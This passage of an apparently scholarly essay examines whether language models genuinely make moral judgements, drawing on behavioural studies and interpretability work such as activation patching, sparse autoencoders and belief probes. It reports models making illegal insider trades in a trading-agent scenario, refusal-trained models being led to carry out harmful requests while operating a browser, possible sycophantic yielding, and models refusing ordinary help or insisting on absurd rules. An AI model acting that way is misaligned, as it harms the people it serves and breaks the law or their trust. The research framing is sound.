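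Libert and colleagues' measure would count these steady choices in the models' favour, while Hubbard and her colleagues count them against the models. Varying the size of the benefits and harms would be more informative than either approach. If a model still chose safety when that choice would prevent one minor injury a year but poison a river, it would be applying a fixed preference without weighing anything. If it switched its choice at some sensible point, the steady answers might well reflect a weighing of reasons.

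### The same verdict on different grounds

Models and people may agree about an act but attribute different motives to the person who did it. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. In one version he keeps quiet, and in the others he reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated his character and motives from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models, which answered as 200 made-up respondents for each version.

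The models broadly agreed with people about the doctor's character, rating him higher if he reported the fraud, but they disagreed with people about why he did it. The table shows how much the ratings from the smaller human group and the models rose or fell when he reported the fraud.

| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
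| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought a doctor who reported the fraud was dutiful but no more eager to help others, and they suspected him a little more of wanting to harm a colleague. All five models treated the report as a sign that he wanted to help. People who suspected hostility also thought somewhat less of his character, but this connection was weaker or absent in four of the five models.

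An examiner who had asked only about the doctor's character would have concluded that the models judge whistleblowers as people do. The study does not show that the models' view of him is less accurate than people's, because the story leaves his motives open and the human respondents may have been too cynical. It also does not show that people or models worked out his motives before judging his character, because each respondent gave both ratings together. Wu and Dreher also warn that many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can make a connection look weaker than it is.

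### Acting on the verdict

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Seth Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, which is the disposition to act on them. A person can have either without the other. Lazar thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, but he acknowledges that his research has mostly been about analytical competence.

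There is some evidence that models' choices do not always match what they say. Wasson and colleagues cite a finding that the values models claim to have do not predict their later judgements. Kilov and colleagues cite research on models trained to refuse harmful requests. When these models were operating a web browser, people could easily get them to carry out such requests.

Libert and colleagues measured only the models' conduct. They used a published scenario in which an agent managing investments can trade illegally on inside information. They ran it 300 times for each model at each of eleven settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never made the trade. Mistral Small made it in 59 to 76 per cent of runs. DeepSeek V3.1 made it in 5 per cent of runs at the lowest temperature but in 53 per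 cent at a moderate one. Rewording the scenario could change a model's rate by almost 89 percentage points.

The researchers did not compare these trades with the same models' answers when asked whether insider trading is wrong. It would be surprising if any of them approved of it, since it is illegal and nearly everything written about it condemns it. If DeepSeek does condemn it in conversation, it often acts against its own verdict when trading.

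People also act against their own moral verdicts. Many of Milgram's volunteers protested that the shocks were wrong but kept giving them. Their visible distress suggests that the verdict still meant something to them. A model that condemns insider trading and then does it may just be continuing two different kinds of text, an ethics lesson and a trader's working day. Telling the model halfway through the task that insider trading is wrong, or asking for its view before it decides, would help show whether it is doing this or acting against a verdict that matters to it, as the volunteers did. If the reminder stopped the trades, that would show the verdict can at least affect what the model does.

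Refusing to act can be a sign of the same gap. Lazar reports that models often insist that users obey rules, even absurd or unjust ones. When he was looking for people who had asked for help getting around such rules, OpenAI's Codex flatly refused to assist him. Anthropic's Claude was reluctant and explained its concerns, but agreed once he had answered them. Claude seems to have responded to his reasons, but a sycophantic model would also have given in. One test would be to press Claude equally hard with a bad argument. If it gave in to that too, Lazar's persistence would explain the change better than his reasons.

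### People are inconsistent too

A defender of the models could object that people would fail many of these tests. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that the order and framing of moral choices can reverse people's preferences too. People also often can't explain their verdicts. Psychologists call it "moral dumbfounding" when someone condemns a harmless but taboo act, such as eating one's dead dog, finds that none of their reasons applies, and still condemns it. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on such cases. If inconsistency or an inability to give reasons showed that a verdict does not rest on moral reasons, very few human verdicts would count as resting on them.

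This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect consistency or a full explanation, but it doesn't excuse a system whose verdicts depend as much on the wording as on the facts. Imagine two people who each hear many wordings of the nurse's story, and many of a version where the neighbour had asked her to look. One condemns her in about 90 per cent of the original tellings and 10 per cent of the others, with an occasional lapse when the wording is strange. The other condemns her about half the time in both versions, depending on the wording. Both are inconsistent, but only the first responds to the neighbour's consent.

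A reasonable standard is therefore that changes in the morally relevant facts should affect a person's or a model's verdicts much more than irrelevant changes do. This should apply to unfamiliar and cluttered cases as well as textbook ones, and to actions as well as statements. The standard doesn't require perfection or eloquence. Claude Sonnet's decisions about the upgrade meet part of it, since they closely followed the cost to the customer. A 99-point gap between two wordings of the same task fails to meet the standard.

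Libert and colleagues tested only models, so nobody knows exactly how well people would do. Zhu and Lazar rightly want researchers to give people and models the same tasks. If ordinary employees also changed their minds about a chemical leak when someone rephrased the memo, the models' instability would count less against them, but it would still be a reason not to put models in charge of the factory.

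The standard also gives a fair result for people who can't explain their verdicts. A colleague of the nurse might feel uneasy when she sees the file open, but be unable to say why. Suppose her unease disappears when she hears that the neighbour had asked the nurse to look, but stays when she hears that the nurse was on her lunch break. Then her unease depends on the neighbour's consent, even if she never mentions it.

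## What has been measured inside language models

We can only infer from the colleague's reactions what her unease depends on, but researchers can examine some language models more directly. The developers of "open-weight" models publish the numbers that make them up, so anyone can inspect each step of a model's calculation, change one, and run it again. In principle, this could show whether "It was wrong" comes from the same part of the calculation as "Most people think it was wrong". Studies so far have compared other things, but they show how such a test might work.

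### Finding the parts that change an answer

A model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words. Even a very small model can have several hundred heads.

Activation patching is one way to find which attention heads affect a model's answer. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes it as exchanging a component's activity and measuring how much the prediction changes. Suppose a model is given "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" and favours "wrong" as the next word. Researchers run it again with "Comforting" in place of "Mocking", record one head's output, and copy that output into the run about mocking. If the answer moves towards "right", the head carries some of the difference between the two phrases. Researchers can also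 remove a head, for instance by replacing its output with its average output, and check whether the model still gives different answers for mocking and comforting.

A third method uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a piece of information in the model's internal numbers. A probe can show that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

Patching has limits too. *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that the results depend on which inputs researchers compare and how they score the answer. A head that changes an answer may only be passing on what another part of the model computed.

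### The same heads for morals and manners

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used patching and removal to study moral verdicts. They noticed that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about morality, asks for a verdict on someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". An attention head that changes the answer might be responding to any of these.

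To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases, one better and one worse, that differ by only a few words. In the moral pairs, the difference concerns harm, honesty or consent, for example. In a second group it concerns prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, as with inspecting a tent or forgetting it before a camping trip. A third group, which they call descriptive, compares better and worse things or situations. Five annotators who did not know the categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

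The researchers gave these phrases to 14 open-weight models that were small by current standards, with 1 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Each phrase ended in "is morally" or just "is". Two sentences about a sunny day and a flat tyre came first, to encourage the models to continue with a word like "good" or "bad".

The score for a phrase is the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving ones. Suppose comforting the child scores 0.5 and mocking him scores −0.3. If copying one head from the first run into the second raises the score for mocking to −0.1, that head has an effect of 0.2. The researchers then divided each head's effect by the total for all heads:

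share of head *h* = |*e*ₕ| / Σ |*eₖ*|

where *e* is the effect and the sum runs over every head in the model. This step matters because, in an earlier comparison, almost every head had larger effects on the moral pairs than on the control pairs. Without it, half the heads or more in each untuned model would have looked moral.

For each model, Liga and colleagues had already picked ten heads that changed its answers on an older set of moral pairs. They then divided the share of the effect that these heads carried on the new moral pairs by their share on the pairs about other norms. A ratio well above 1 would have suggested that the model has components specific to morality. The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). So the heads carried a similar share of the effect whether the pairs concerned moral wrongs,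 such as mocking a child, or breaches of other norms, such as forgetting a tent.

Removing these heads also reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by about a fifth to a quarter. The reduction was at least as large for other norms as for morality. The test was repeated on 400 sentences from ETHICS, an existing benchmark, which range from training a dog to shake hands to smothering a baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the scores of acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 per cent, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 per cent.

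These results don't count against the idea that models judge, because people may also use one general ability to evaluate both morals and manners, though psychologists disagree about this. But the heads are not specific to conduct either. A further test used pairs such as winning and losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person who has done nothing to deserve praise or blame. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms.

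The models can nevertheless identify which norm a phrase involves. When a phrase ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category 81 to 92 per cent of the time. This information had only a small effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing it weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11 per cent and affected the other preferences less or not at all.

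### Patterns that follow the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that learns to pick out recurring patterns, called "features", in a model's internal numbers. Researchers often label a feature by what seems to activate it. The features that had separated moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally". They were 70 to 99 per cent as active on descriptive phrases, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", as on moral ones. When the researchers dropped "morally" from the moral phrases, activity fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of its earlier level.

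Geach's point that moral words are no sign of a moral judgement therefore also applies inside a model. These features are active in a sentence about the harvest, so "moral judgement" would be the wrong label for them. The models may still have a better indicator of moral content, since the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two phrases in each pair.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a study that instead used six probes, trained for concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. The patterns for these concerns overlapped but did not merge into a single moral detector. When a dilemma set two concerns against each other, the models' internal numbers mostly reflected the conflict, and the study concludes that models represent the tension and "not a pre-resolved judgment". In this respect the models resemble Frege's committee members,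 who understand the question before they have answered it. But a model might still settle the matter at a later step, and a representation of the conflict would also be useful to a system that only had to explain why people disagree.

### What the study did not compare

The "descriptive" pairs in Liga and colleagues' study evaluate things or situations, such as a harvest after drought and a harvest after steady rain. None of them reports an opinion, so none describes a moral claim in the way that "Most people think that mocking a child is wrong" does. The study therefore does not compare "people say it is wrong" with "it is wrong".

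Its results are compatible with a model judging moral claims or only predicting what people would say about them. A model that finishes "Mocking a crying child is" by predicting what people would say also has to distinguish good from bad, and might use the same ten attention heads to do it.

It is also unclear how much these heads matter when a model does not have to produce an evaluative word. When the researchers showed the models both phrases and had them choose "A" or "B", removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. The researchers also gave all the models plain text to complete, including those tuned for conversation, so the study does not show how a chatbot answers someone who asks for its opinion.

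### What a character believes and what is so

Other researchers have studied how models keep one person's belief apart from the facts, mostly using stories about everyday objects such as milk and coloured cups. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) is an early example. In one of its stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. The researchers trained probes on a model's attention heads to tell whether a statement about the milk was true, and whether Noor would think it true. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not tell what Noor would think, but those on a few heads in the middle layers were right over 80 per cent of the time.

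They then pushed the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that marks a statement as false but believed by Noor. One model, Mistral-7B, became more accurate on questions about characters with false beliefs, rising from 33 to 66 per cent, but its accuracy on characters with true beliefs fell from 95 to 85 per cent. So the information affects the answers. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that representations of other people's beliefs are sensitive even to changes in the prompt that should make no difference.

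Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to match what is true in the story, so they go too far when they treat the information about the milk itself as the model's own belief. A reader of Sherlock Holmes can track who committed the murder and whom Watson suspects without believing that anyone actually died.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han gave models texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. One small part of a model's internal numbers held the colour. Replacing its contents changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief, so this part did not determine whether a colour was treated as real or as believed. A separate part, at the point where the question is asked, selected which colour to give. By swapping in that part from another text, the researchers could make a model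 give the colour Anna believed the cup to be instead of the real one, or the reverse, every time they tried. Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), reports that models use the same arrangement for fiction and hypothetical situations.

This looks a little like Frege's distinction, since the same content can appear as a fact or as somebody's opinion. But the text states that the cup is really red, so the model can answer by repeating the text. A test of moral judgement can't fairly include such a statement. If the researchers wrote "In reality, what the nurse did was wrong", they would be giving the model the verdict they wanted it to reach.

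### What a model itself treats as true

Finding out what a model treats as true is harder when the text does not state what is true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) tested methods meant to find a model's knowledge without being given the correct answers. The task was to say whether a film review was positive. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", the methods found Alice's opinion instead. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reports an adjustment that improved average accuracy. A search for a model's moral beliefs could similarly find the majority's opinion instead, and researchers would have no agreed answers that might reveal the mistake.

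Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a probe trained on true and false factual statements to study models playing historical figures. A model playing Darwin, for example, may assert that light travels through an invisible "aether". The probe's scores were scaled so that 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B on sample answers in character changed the scores of such claims by only 0.05, and the model defended the claims 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more thorough kind of character training changed the scores by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62 per cent of the time.

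The largest shift came from training on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in general. Claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people who committed them moved by 0.28. This suggests that a model's outputs are role-play to different degrees, since some training mostly changes what the model says, while other training also changes which claims the probe classifies as true.

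Some of those claims are close to moral ones, but the researchers did not compare them with reports of what other people think. They also acknowledge that the probe may detect how likely a statement is to appear in text. This is a serious problem for moral claims, because people often write sentences like "Snooping is wrong", and the probe could respond to that whether or not the model believes it.

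### The missing experiment

An experiment on describing and judging could begin with four versions of the nurse's case. In two of them the neighbour had asked her to check his file, and in two he had not. Within each pair, the people of her town condemn her in one version and approve in the other. The model would complete two sentences about every version:

- "Most people in the town think that what she did was"
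- "What she did was"

The first answer should depend on the town's opinion, and the second should depend on the neighbour's consent if the model responds to the facts. Researchers would look for the parts of the model that carry the town's opinion, then copy their activity from a version in which the town approves into one in which it condemns her. If the second answer also changed from "wrong" to "fine", the model would be basing its verdict on the town's opinion. Copying would be more informative than removing heads like those Liga and colleagues found, because removal might damage both answers simply by making it harder for the model to tell good from bad.

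Even if the second answer stayed the same, the model might be relying on an opinion that the text doesn't mention, such as its estimate of what most Americans would think. A second stage would therefore leave out the town and compare "Most Americans think that this is" with "This is". It would need cases where the model completes the two differently. The researchers would find a direction in the model's internal numbers that raises or lowers its estimate of American opinion, shift the numbers along that direction, and check whether the verdict changes with the estimate. They would also shift the verdict and check whether the estimate changes.

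| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Changing the estimate changes the verdict, but not the reverse | The verdict is a report of opinion without the words "most Americans think", or the model defers to the majority |
| Changing the verdict changes the estimate, but not the reverse | The model assumes that other people share its verdict, as people often do |
| Each changes the other | Both depend on something shared, perhaps a general sense of good and bad |
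| Neither changes the other | The verdict does not depend on the model's estimate of American opinion |

Even with the last result, the model could still be repeating some other group's view, such as that of its developers' raters, so the researchers would have to repeat the test for each likely group. They would also need to vary the wording. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that a user's opinion shifts a model's internal numbers more when it begins with "I believe" than when it begins with "they believe", although this wording has no bearing on whether the opinion is right.

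*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) makes part of the comparison. The study asked models whether it is right to report someone, whether people do report, and what the model itself would do. But the second question is about what people do, not what they think is right, and many people fail to report things they think they should. The study also did not examine what produced the models' answers.

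### Which accounts of judgement this could support

Such an experiment would be most useful to cognitivists, who think a moral judgement is a belief. If a model represented the act as wrong, separately from its estimates of what various people think, and its verdicts depended on that representation, that would be good evidence of something like a moral belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four tests for whether an internal state counts as a belief: it should be accurate, be consistent with the model's other states, work in the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. The experiment described here would mainly address the last test. Accuracy is the hardest to apply to morality, because researchers would first need to know which acts are wrong.

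The heads that Liga and colleagues found help to sort things into good and bad, so an expressivist might see them as the beginnings of an attitude. But a model could use the same ability only to predict other people's judgements, as a film critic who hates musicals can predict which ones the public will enjoy. To show that a model has an attitude or accepts a norm, researchers would have to connect these heads with what it does over time, including when keeping to the norm has disadvantages for the model. Experiments in which models chose between two options had mixed results and don't settle the question.

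The same goes for motivational internalism. Suppose a model worked as a hospital's assistant, and researchers changed its internal verdict on reading a neighbour's file. If the model then began to open such files, that would connect the verdict with action, as Smith's view requires of a rational judge. It would not satisfy someone who thinks a motive has to be felt. It also would not show that the model could question its own aims, as Sparks requires, because a fixed rule could connect a verdict with an action too. On Tresan's view, whether the model's belief is a moral one depends on what motivates the other members of its community, so the missing evidence is outside the model.
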